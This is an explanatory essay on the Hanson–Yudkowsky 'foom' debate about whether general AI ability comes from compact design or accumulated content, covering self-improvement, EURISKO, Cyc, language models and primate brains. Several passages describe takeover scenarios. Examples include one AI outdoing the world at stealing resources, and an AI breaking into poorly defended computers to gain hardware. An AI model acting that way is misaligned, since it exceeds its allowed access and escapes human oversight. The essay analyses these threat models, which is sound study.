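# Architecture or accumulated content: where general ability comes from, from the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to large language models

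## What the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence means a machine that could do most of the mental work people do, as opposed to one job such as playing chess or sorting post. Researchers disagree about what such a machine would mostly consist of. On one view, intelligence rests on a small number of deep ideas about how to think and learn, and a machine built on them would learn everything else for itself. On the rival view, a capable mind is mostly a huge accumulation of facts, skills and routines, and no clever design can replace the work of accumulating them. The answer matters in practice because one laboratory could find a few deep ideas in a single year, whereas a huge accumulation looks more like the work of a whole economy over a long time.

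The best-known argument over the question took place in late 2008 between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written on the economic effects of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. In 2013 the institute published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, along with the transcript of a live debate from 2011 and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

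Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the probability that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. Their dispute about deep ideas and accumulated knowledge mattered to them largely because it affected these estimates.

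### The terms

*Architecture* is the general design of a thinking system, including its structure and the procedure by which it learns. *Content* is what the system knows or has learned. A baby's ability to learn whatever language her household speaks is part of her architecture, and the Portuguese she speaks at five is content. Content includes facts that programmers enter by hand, skills, the culture that a society passes on, and the trained numbers inside a neural network. In the 2011 debate, Hanson added that the architecture in question is one for growth, a structure that could build itself up once somebody gave it some sense organs or access to the internet.

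*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is distinct from both architecture and content, though Hanson tends to group it with content. After the 2011 debate, he wrote that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast mental content and computational resources, and that general design would be a minor addition. *Generality* is competence across many unrelated tasks, including ones the system's builders did not anticipate. A pocket calculator lacks generality, even though it does arithmetic better than any person.

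*Foom* is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise of one AI system far above everything else. In 2008 he gave the timescale as weeks or hours, though he also wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, later described the scenario. A small team with a small AI finds one big innovation in the system's design. The AI improves so much that it and the team quickly find several more, while everyone else's systems improve much less. With these innovations, the one system outdoes the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself further. The whole process takes between hours and months. Hanson pointed out that believing in foom requires more than believing that machines will one day be far smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or even that a world of smart machines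 would innovate much faster than ours does.

A gain is *local* if it stays with one project and does not spread through the economy. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that most of his critics objected to the speed of foom, while Hanson objected to its being local. Progress is *lumpy* if a few large innovations account for much of the gain. Hanson writes in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that unusually lumpy progress is the main reason he can see to expect local gains in AI, since a team that finds a large innovation might jump far ahead of the others.

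A big innovation might not put one competitor far ahead, because it can also spread. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Dependence on a few crucial design choices widens the gap, while leaks of information, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products narrow it. Farming and industry were among the largest innovations in history, but Hanson thought they left competitors much less unequal than some earlier upheavals had, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

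A *discontinuity* is a jump well beyond what the earlier trend would have predicted, such as a score that rises by two points a year for a decade and then by twenty in a single year. Whether a jump shows up depends on what people measure. One reader answered Hanson's post on lumpiness with the example of the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the largest nuclear explosion anyone could set off, and then together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Someone tracking the yield would have seen a single leap, even though the engineering work was steady.

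### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about foom tend to bundle three claims:

(a) A modest number of insights would be enough to specify the general design of a mind. In 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten were still missing.

(b) A capable mind needs a vast stock of content. Hanson said that having lots of good, powerful stuff in a mind is what matters.

(c) Gains will come suddenly and to one project.

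People usually pair the view that general ability comes from a compact design with the expectation of a sudden local jump, and the view that it comes from vast content with the expectation of slow, shared progress. Yudkowsky (2017) wrote *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* after a Go program had surpassed its predecessors without learning from human games. He described Hanson's position as one such pairing, in which accumulated human knowledge prevents rapid gains in many domains at once. The pairings are natural, but either claim in a pair could be true without the other.

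A program that plans car journeys can be built around a short method, such as the one Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The method keeps a list of the quickest known time to each junction. It repeatedly picks the junction that is quickest to reach among those it hasn't yet dealt with, and checks whether driving through it shortens the way to its neighbours, until it picks the destination. The method fits on a page, but it is useless without a map, and a map of a continent holds many millions of stretches of road, with their lengths, speed limits and one-way signs. The program therefore has a compact design and needs a vast amount of content, and there is no contradiction between the two.

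Whether one company will suddenly leave its competitors behind depends on how fast the content can come in and who else can get it. If survey vans collect the map slowly and the surveyors sell it to anyone, progress will be gradual and shared. If one company instead writes a program that reads roads off satellite photographs, it could map the whole planet within days. That gain is sudden, and it is also local if the company keeps the program to itself. If the company publishes the program and anyone can buy the photographs, the gain is sudden but not local. The page of method and the enormous map are the same in all three cases.

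Yudkowsky's scenario in the live debate resembles the satellite case. A small team finds the key insights and builds an AI, which then absorbs a great deal of existing content from the internet very quickly because it can understand what it finds. His view allowed that a capable mind needs to know a lot, but he thought the right design would make that knowledge easy to acquire. Hanson replied that the design would have to be so good that a machine that started out knowing almost nothing would, after a few weeks, know more than the rest of the world put together. He thought this was possible but very unlikely. Their central disagreement is about how fast one system can turn raw material into competence compared with everybody else combined, and that speed can't be determined by counting insights.

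A sudden jump could also happen without any insight into the design of minds. Hanson's 2011 example was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. An almost correct model would be useless, but a correct one would work as well as the person and know everything that person knows. If computing were cheap by then, the first group to succeed could make many fast copies. Hanson granted that this scenario fits Yudkowsky's worries much better, although he expected computing still to be expensive at that point. In 2017 he allowed for another route, in which a system reaches a size where some threshold or economy of scale gives it abilities out of proportion to its share of the world's resources.

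"Suddenly and to one project" contains two separate claims. During the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson seemed to switch between denying that a vastly faster learner was possible and denying that one group would get it first. The complaint is partly justified, because Hanson's firmest objections, about trade, leaks and the number of contributors, concern who gets there first. They are compatible with every laboratory crossing the same threshold in the same month.

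### How a neural network learns

In 2008 the argument was largely about AI that people would write by hand, in which the design is fairly easy to tell apart from the facts. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and the two are harder to separate in them.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Programmers choose how many layers there are, how they connect and what rule will adjust the weights, but not the weights themselves, which start out random. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, but a few hundred lines of code are enough to define a network of its kind.

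Training a language model begins with a very large corpus of text, which a program cuts into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. The network receives a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the network, shown everything but the last word, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. It would be 0.51 at a probability of 0.6, and zero at certainty.

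Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which measures how much the penalty would rise if that weight went up a little. The training rule moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty.

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.295. In *pretraining*, the program updates all the weights this way, then repeats the process with more text an enormous number of times. The sentence about Paris remains in the finished network only as many tiny changes to the weights, mixed with the changes from every other sentence.

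Some of what builds up this way resembles facts and some resembles methods. A network can lower its penalty on the sums in its training text by memorising them, but learning a procedure for adding would also lower its penalty on sums that are not in the text.

Systems can also learn from sources other than text. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which the system generates its own training data by playing against itself or posing itself problems.

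### Where "content" went

In a language model, the most obvious reading is that the network's layout and training rule are the architecture and the weights are the content. The text is also content, of an older kind that people wrote down before any network existed. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues emphasize the text. They class large models with writing, print and internet search, as ways for people to use information that other people have accumulated. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, credits the idea to the psychologist Alison Gopnik in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). If this view is right, a language model's success comes from content in very nearly Hanson's sense.

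Weights also hold procedures, which makes the distinction harder to apply. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that small transformers (the network design behind most language models) can learn fully general algorithms for addition, rather than just memorizing answers. Whether such an algorithm counts as architecture or content depends on whose definition is used. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the line between knowing how and knowing that blurs in an AI, but that in practice one can often still tell cognitive algorithms from cognitive content. He thought the power lay in the algorithms. Hanson counted routines and strategies as content, and told Yudkowsky in 2011 that if a head holds a million little pieces, he would call most of them content even where Yudkowsky might say architecture. By 2017 he was using "architectural" change to mean any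 discrete change with big consequences. That definition makes it nearly a tautology that architecture matters, so the interesting question becomes how often such changes occur.

Not everyone agrees that the design is compact, either. In *How Lumpy AI Services* (2019), Hanson conceded that machine-learning systems impress people because they seem to have less visible structure than the systems they replaced, but argued that even the best have a lot of structure and that systems of much larger scope will need a lot more.

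Judgments of the old debate can therefore mix two kinds of content, text and weights. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Hanson the point about human content, in this case text, because the systems then causing excitement relied so heavily on imitating human experts. The same commenter gave Yudkowsky a related point, this one about weights, because developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse almost nothing from the old ones, which would be strange if content were scarce.

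## 2008 to 2013: a few deep insights or a vast stock of knowledge

In 2008 no program had anything like general ability, so Hanson and Yudkowsky argued from the evolution of life, the growth of economies, the history of computing, and a few AI projects that had stalled. Their book spreads these arguments over some 700 pages, including a long report that Yudkowsky finished in 2013, and neither man sets out his whole case in one place.

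### What changes when an AI works on itself

Yudkowsky began by dividing problem-solving into levels (pp. 236–238). An engineer designing a bridge works at the *object level*, where specific tasks are done. She draws on *knowledge*, such as how much weight steel can support, and on *metaknowledge*, discoveries about how to make discoveries, such as the scientific method. The *cognitive* level consists of the algorithms her neurons run, most of which she can't observe. The *metacognitive* level is the process that built those algorithms. For humans this is natural selection, and for an AI it is initially the programmers.

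A change at one of the deeper levels affects everything that rests on it, but changes at higher levels seldom affect the deeper ones. People have improved their bridges, physics and scientific method, and each improvement made others easier, but the design of their brains has hardly changed since farming began (p. 59).

An AI could break this pattern. Writing a chess program is an ordinary object-level task, which the AI finishes with the mind it has. Designing a better way to store and retrieve memories than some existing method X also looks like an ordinary task, but if the AI's own memory runs on X, the AI can install the better method in itself (p. 240). It then has a better memory for every later task, including the next redesign, so its object-level work has become the process that builds its mind. Yudkowsky called this *recursive self-improvement* and thought it different in kind from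 anything in human history, where advances such as farming fed more thinkers but did not change how their brains worked.

Hanson tested the layered picture against history (pp. 67–69). If changes at the deeper levels matter most, the great accelerations in history should coincide with them, and he thought they didn't. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar amount, although only the first involved a new kind of mind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help anyone grow food. Hanson also pointed out that an AI with full power to change its own design might lack the wisdom to do so usefully.

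Yudkowsky answered that growth rates were the wrong thing to measure (pp. 73–74). He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that spends 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. When it replaces the old kind, the land may support fewer wolves than before, even though evolution has found a better design. He was interested in how fast a process finds better designs, and counts of wolves, people or bushels of grain are a poor guide to that. The reply is reasonable, but it left his theory with little that anyone could check. Hanson made the same objection (p. 78), and he later argued that people should try out new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future (pp. 270–271). Yudkowsky thought this asked too much, since several theories can fit the same history equally well (p. 288).

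### Flatline or blow up

The mathematical form of Yudkowsky's argument is a contrast between two equations (p. 245). In the first, *y* is the total progress so far and *t* is time:

y = f(t)

Progress follows a schedule here, and having made a lot of it already doesn't speed up the rest. With feedback, the equation becomes:

dy/dt = f(y)

The left side is the rate at which *y* grows, which now depends on how much progress there has already been. Yudkowsky's example was money. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and spends all the interest still has $100,000 after 25 years. If she reinvests four-fifths of the interest, her holding grows by 4% a year and reaches about $270,000.

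Feedback has a much stronger effect when the original schedule is already exponential. Yudkowsky used Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he took to happen every eighteen months (pp. 320–322). He imagined that the chip researchers were software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling would take them eighteen months. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months, and the one after that four and a half. The total would never exceed thirty-six months, however many doublings there were. In symbols, dy/dt = e^y has the solution y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C. Yudkowsky noted that physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity, and that nobody should take the scenario as a forecast.

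He meant it to show the difference between using computers and running on them. A reader had objected that Moore's Law must already be recursive because chip designers use computers. Yudkowsky suggested testing this by giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future and seeing how much faster the next chip arrived (pp. 318–319). He guessed that a doubling would take seventeen months instead of eighteen. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

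Feedback can also die out. A compiler translates code into instructions for a machine, and an optimizing compiler makes the translated code run faster. If programmers run such a compiler on its own code, it may come out 20% faster. The extra speed might let it find a few more improvements, for a total of 24%, then 24.8%, but the total would never exceed 25% (p. 154). Each gain is a fifth of the one before. Yudkowsky called this ratio *k*, a term from nuclear physics for the average number of new fissions that one fission sets off. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, and with the fifty-seventh layer *k* reached 1.0006. Once they had withdrawn the control rod far enough, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes (pp. 138–140), whereas it would have levelled off if *k* had been 0.9994.

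Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up" (p. 249). He argued that an early AI would be too weak to improve itself much, so its programmers would have to push it along. At some point its improvements would start to produce further improvements, and progress would become extremely fast. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

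The equations also allow outcomes between stopping and exploding. Suppose the rate of progress is the square root of progress so far, so that dy/dt = √y, and start from y = 1. Then *y* reaches 4 after two units of time, 16 after six and 64 after fourteen. Each quadrupling takes twice as long as the last, but growth never stops. Many other rules with diminishing returns behave similarly. Yudkowsky's keyhole is therefore a claim about the returns to redesigning a mind and the speed of computers compared with people. His main evidence was that evolution had produced human brains without any visible slowdown. He admitted one possible loophole, that intelligent designers might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not (p. 250).

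Hanson challenged the idea of recursion, asking why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive when many innovations have widened the range of things people can usefully change, and each has made it easier to improve the rest (p. 159). He also said that growth doesn't always accelerate when several factors help one another grow (p. 325). Yudkowsky answered that the question was whether one factor had a tremendous or merely a fractional effect on another. Hanson replied that he didn't know where to draw the line outside a very simple model (p. 328). Yudkowsky didn't believe that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff numerically (p. 268).

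### How few insights, and how small a computer

Yudkowsky's expectation that one team could get there first also rested on what he meant by an insight. He defined it as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve (p. 142). Calculus is an example, because it made many problems in physics easy at once. He contrasted a programmer who understands addition, and so needs only the general rule, with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and then the ability to add six to odd numbers. The creatures go on picking up special cases until these cover nearly everything they meet and general addition would no longer give them any advantage.

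In 2011, Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights were still missing and that a small group could conceivably find them (p. 445). Hanson agreed that insights differ enormously in scope, but he thought they probably followed something like a power law, with a few broad ones and a great many narrow ones (p. 144). If so, somebody could discover several broad insights and still be a long way from a working mind.

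Yudkowsky also thought that hardware was not the obstacle. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, and in a 2008 comment Yudkowsky said he suspected the estimate was too high. He thought a mind roughly as formidable as a person's could probably run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, and maybe one from 1996. If a superintelligence designed the mind, a much smaller machine might be enough (pp. 256–257). He called this a rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

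A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything the brain does in one second must take no more than a hundred sequential steps. A processor of 2008 could perform two billion in that time. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain mostly made up for its slow neurons by running an enormous number of them in parallel, and that a well-designed program wouldn't need so many (p. 266). On this view, ordinary desktop computers were already powerful enough to think, but nobody knew how to make them do it. If only a few ideas were missing, the first team to have them could jump ahead very quickly.

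More hardware could still matter in his account. He described an AI improving itself so slowly that its present plans would take fifty years (pp. 261–264). It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough to rent a large number of machines. Its improvements now run on thousands of times as much hardware, which could push *k* above one. He was clear that a badly designed program would gain very little from the same extra hardware.

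### Thousands of small insights

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool (pp. 3–4). Its staff make tools that help them make better tools. They keep the best ones to themselves and go on improving them until the company's costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always helped people make other tools, and that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He added that no more than three in history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

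The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people should use computers to improve their own thinking, including their thinking about how to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools didn't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools (p. 10). He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had been able to see the tools of 2008.

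Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools did not help with the most important part of the work, the thinking (pp. 167–172). Suppose a writer believes that a fifth of her effort goes into fighting the typewriter, when the real figure is a fiftieth. Cutting and pasting on a screen will then make her about 2% more productive instead of 20%, because most of the work of writing happens in her head. Engelbart also depended on other people, who sold him chips and electricity and made most of the advances in computing. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, working 50% faster speeds up the whole by only half a percent. Yudkowsky thought an UberTool would be different if it were itself a mind and could take over more and more of this outside work.

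This explains well why Engelbart stayed small, but Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that any team that depends on the rest of the economy can gain only a small lead. His case therefore requires an AI that can do for itself most of what its makers used to get from thousands of other people. Hanson's reasons for doubting UberTool apply equally to any AI project that still needs those people.

In February 2010 Hanson made the same point with a joke about cities (pp. 231–233). The land in and around New York was worth some $28 trillion in 2006, largely because of how the city is organized, which nobody understands in any depth. Hanson imagined that some geniuses worked out a mathematical theory of cities and used it to design a vastly better one. Everybody would want to move there, and the designers could spend the trillions they earned on still better theories, until they ruled the world. Hanson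 called this the "city-ularity". Nobody fears it, he wrote, because nobody expects such a theory. A city works well when its people have got a great many interdependent details right. He thought that minds were similar, and that both improve best by gradual steps.

The comparison holds up well in one respect, since a change to one part of a large program can easily break another. It is weaker for experiments, because researchers can copy a program, alter the copy and test it the same afternoon, while planners can't build ten thousand trial versions of New York and keep the best one. Hanson accepted in 2008 that a new architecture could affect growth rates, but said he had trouble believing people would soon find one that made such a large difference (p. 217).

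### EURISKO and Cyc

Hanson and Yudkowsky had one real case to argue over, because the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had tried something close to each approach in turn.

His first system, EURISKO, dates from the early 1980s (pp. 154–155). It used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to design things such as computer chips and fleets of spaceships for a war game called Traveller. Heuristics could also operate on other heuristics, and some existed to suggest new ones. For example, EURISKO started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Most of the intellectual effort went into writing the rules in a form that the program could alter without breaking them. EURISKO became champion at Traveller without ever having played against a human.

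Then Eurisko stopped improving. Lenat had been helping it by weeding out bad heuristics, but he couldn't push it any further. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built. He thought it stalled because it altered its rules either blindly or by simple procedures, without insight, the kind of abstract understanding that lets a person skip most of the possibilities (p. 155).

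Lenat concluded instead from the same failure that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that their architecture matters less than researchers believe. In his next project, Cyc, he tried to supply the knowledge by hand. Its staff write facts about the world in a formal language, and a program called an inference engine draws conclusions from them. If one entry states that Bob works as an engineer and another that anyone who works as an engineer is an adult, the engine can conclude that Bob is an adult. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the company's own recent count as 25 million axioms (statements of this kind) and 40,000 predicates (relations such as "works as").

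In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that the central assumption behind Cyc was that content is the bottleneck (pp. 227–228). In their view, researchers could get only so far by adjusting architecture, implementation and ways of representing knowledge, and eventually somebody had to put the knowledge in. The code was there to support the knowledge, and the Cyc team changed it only when it couldn't accommodate a new fact.

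Hanson found this plausible. He wrote that earlier researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch, and that the Cyc project had built up a knowledge base of spectacular size and scope. He added that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take seriously the lesson its creator, Lenat, had learned from it (pp. 226–227). Hand-coding was only the first stage of the plan for Cyc, which was meant to learn for itself once it had enough knowledge to read and ask good questions. Hanson followed Lenat in thinking that an AI needed a great deal of knowledge before it could educate itself by reading, whereas Yudkowsky thought it needed the right algorithms.

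Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless and proposed a test to show why (p. 228). The test is to replace every English name in a program with a random, meaningless symbol and see what the program can still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would pass, because it would play exactly as well if its code referred to the queen as G0417. In Cyc, the statement about Bob would become something like "G0021 G0007 G0350". The inference engine could still derive new strings of symbols from old ones, but nothing would connect them with people or jobs. Yudkowsky thought Cyc might keep a grasp of a few simple mathematical objects, such as the number four, but that the rest of its apparent knowledge had been in the minds of the people reading the English words.

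Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action. If somebody replaced every word you spoke or heard with a new random symbol, you couldn't converse either, so the test would be a terrible way to find out what you know (p. 229). He had a point about conversation, but a person whose words were scrambled could still recognise an apple, cook dinner and find the way home, and Cyc had no comparable contact with the world. Yudkowsky answered that a chimpanzee can learn to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", although nobody can explain to it what they mean. Hanson thought researchers should develop whatever weak abilities were most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best place to start (p. 230).

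The test is harder to apply to systems that find structure for themselves. Today's language models start in roughly the position the test puts Cyc in, because each token reaches the network as an arbitrary number. The network has to learn anything it represents about Paris from how those numbers occur together.

Yudkowsky said at the 2011 debate that every passing year had further falsified the idea that Cyc was promising (p. 476). After the debate, Hanson conceded that Cyc might not have enough information, or might hold it in the wrong format (p. 496). He kept the general view that had drawn him to Cyc, but it no longer depended on people typing in facts. He wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously, and that newly proposed architectures were almost always rearrangements of older ones (p. 497). One of his examples was Watson,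 the IBM program that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He credited its success to the combination of many small contributions. He also cited the argument by Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, that massive data beats elegant theories.

### Whether machines can trade what they know

If AI systems can share their knowledge and improvements, gains will spread through the economy and no single project will get far ahead. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think AI systems couldn't share in this way.

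He started with AI practice in 2008 (pp. 278–280). A programmer could buy databases of chess games, but not ready-made understanding to plug into a new chess program. It was easier to train each program from scratch on raw examples, and cheaper computing would make this easier still. The designs presented at AI conferences differed so much that even agreeing on a common language for facts would be an immense job. Even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing knowledge. If both saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, anything they later built on those concepts would in effect be in different languages.

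Improvements to the code itself would be just as hard to pass on, because a change that helps one design may make no sense in another. General ideas might be easier to share, but only between systems able to understand and apply them. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to do this could already do AI research, so the takeoff would have started before AIs could trade such ideas (p. 281).

Hanson thought the variety showed that the field was young (pp. 339–340). Almost every new technology first appears in a confusing range of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. As people build and use a technology, they learn what works, and the advantages of doing what everyone else does lock in a few popular designs. Visionaries pursue incompatible approaches, while commercial programmers try much harder to match standards and share code. He expected AI to develop the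 same way, and its later convergence on neural networks has largely proved him right.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs could exchange thoughts freely, humans would be like a country in which no one can invest and which can't adopt new technology, because nobody can install an improved algorithm in a brain (p. 282). Hanson had supplied part of the premise when he attributed humans' vast lead over other animals to the enormous difficulty of passing innovations on to them (p. 92). If the same difficulty separates AIs from people, full sharing among AIs could protect the laboratories from one another without protecting anybody else. Hanson's argument about shared designs counts against a takeover by one project but doesn't rule out this outcome.

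Competitors who are able to share may not want to. Yudkowsky had observed early in the debate that they are less likely to share if their values differ, or if each believes that whoever comes first will win everything (p. 16).

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to put the argument in a testable form. The report's central idea is *returns on cognitive reinvestment* (p. 562 onwards). A system can use its thinking to get more computing power, run faster or improve its own design, and each of these gives it more or better thinking to use next time. A system that gets back less than it put in each round will slow to a halt, like the compiler, and one that gets back more will speed up. The returns may also change along the way, because the easiest improvements are made first, while some discoveries make others possible.

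Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the returns curves it believed in and then say which curves history had ruled out. The evidence he considered included human evolution, Moore's Law, and decades of progress in chess programs. This partly addressed Hanson's complaint about untested concepts, although the report raised many more questions than it answered.

Yudkowsky hadn't changed his mind on the main question. He thought that, of the ways to get more intelligence, adding minds helps least, making them bigger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most (p. 601). He expected returns on algorithms to dominate in an intelligence explosion (p. 627). Because he expected AI to be mostly a matter of algorithms, he found it hard to analyse the case of an AI already running on so much hardware that adding more would be difficult, though he allowed that a large agency might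 use huge amounts of hardware from the beginning (p. 628). He also acknowledged that chess programmers had learned from one another's techniques (p. 663), which weakened the case that improvements would stay with whoever made them.

### What each of them expected to see

Neither man put a date on general AI, and in the 2013 report Yudkowsky wrote that nobody, himself included, knew even the decade (p. 682). So the lack of a takeoff by any particular year can't settle much. But both also said a good deal about what would happen on the way.

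Yudkowsky's position in 2008 implied that rival projects would keep using incompatible designs, with each system doing its own learning and keeping its own improvements. It also implied that hand-built stores of facts would keep failing, and that the important advances would come from new insights into thinking and wouldn't need enormous computers. He doubted that an AI could match people at one demanding job, such as research in biology, without a general mind that could learn many others. He compared such an AI to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs (pp. 277–278).

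Yudkowsky described three ways an AI might approach human level (pp. 273–275). It might start out duller than its makers but very fast, improve itself until it understood how it worked, and then take off. Programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence might instead build an AI that modified itself in a careful, predictable way. Or they might push a capable system up to average human ability without its being able to improve itself. He thought this third route less likely and said it would count against his view to some degree. He ruled out programmers smoothly improving such a system past the cleverest people without its ever understanding itself well enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

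Hanson's view implied that competing projects would settle on similar designs and borrow freely from one another. Progress would come from cheaper hardware, larger stocks of knowledge and many modest improvements, and it would be hard to credit any one of them with the result. Hanson also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was as important as Lenat believed (p. 227), and he thought it slightly more likely than not that whole-brain emulations would arrive before human-programmed AI (p. 26). Yudkowsky understood him to expect a large population of AIs, each good at particular kinds of work and none better than people at everything, trading skills in an economy that grew faster and faster as a whole (pp. 275–276). Yudkowsky added that he might well have misunderstood Hanson's view.

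## Apes and humans: better brains or accumulated culture

In their debates, Hanson and Yudkowsky kept returning to evolution, the one process known to have produced general ability. Humans and chimpanzees shared ancestors some six million years ago. Chimpanzees now fish for ants with sticks, while humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in brain design can produce ability in every field at once. Hanson saw the change as a one-time gain that let culture start to accumulate.

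### Two readings of the same step

Yudkowsky began his argument at the 2011 debate with genetics (pp. 447–449). If a piece of brain machinery needed ten separate genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), so natural selection could hardly favour the machinery. Complex organs therefore have to evolve one piece at a time, with each piece becoming common before the next is useful. He thought five million years was too short for evolution to add much this way. He said that brain scans show almost the same areas in chimpanzees and humans, with some larger in humans.

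The results still differ enormously. Chimpanzees have mostly the same architecture as people and know some things that people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest, but they don't have enough relevant content to lead in any branch of science (p. 448). Yudkowsky called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake" and thought this thin layer had cut the time needed to produce new content from millions of years to hours (p. 450). According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Yudkowsky regarded the case as only suggestive evidence that a few final changes to an AI's design might have a similar effect (pp. 522–523).

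Hanson agreed that something had happened to humans, and he thought the obvious explanation was language, which let people pass on insights and accumulate them socially instead of in their genes (p. 455). In his view, some change in architecture may have made this possible, but most of humanity's present power came from what people had built up since. He predicted that if a group of humans with better-designed brains were left by themselves in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them (p. 449).

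Hanson then asked how many more steps like this one there could be. He thought a lone machine would need a series of them to overtake the world, whereas Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough (p. 450). Hanson also asked whether the machine was supposed to accumulate some "metaculture" that people lacked. Yudkowsky answered partly by pointing to speed. A program that did what a brain does, but a million times faster, would do a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds (p. 451).

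They also disagreed about what apes lack. Hanson suspected that chimpanzees fell behind less in intelligence than in social skills, and that they could do many jobs if they were willing to take orders (pp. 449, 463). This explanation is weak, since dogs take orders very well and have contributed no ideas to science. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up symbols as an infant by watching researchers try to teach them to his mother (p. 455). (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, a closely related species.) In a 1993 study, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave Kanzi 660 spoken requests, and he carried out about 72% correctly, against 66% for a two-year-old girl. The girl went on to learn vastly more than Kanzi did.

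### More neurons of the same kind

Yudkowsky's claim that the two brains have much the same parts has held up fairly well. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup, staining the cell nuclei and counting those in a small sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Across primate species, brain weight rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, so a primate brain with 86 billion should weigh about 1.2 kilograms, close to the weight of a human brain. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, and a rodent brain with 86 billion would weigh around 35 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

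About 16 billion of those neurons are in the cerebral cortex, compared with an estimated six billion or so in a chimpanzee. A small genetic change could in principle produce this difference, because the embryo makes cortical neurons from a pool of dividing cells that doubles with each extra round of division. Going from six billion to 16 billion takes fewer than one and a half extra rounds.

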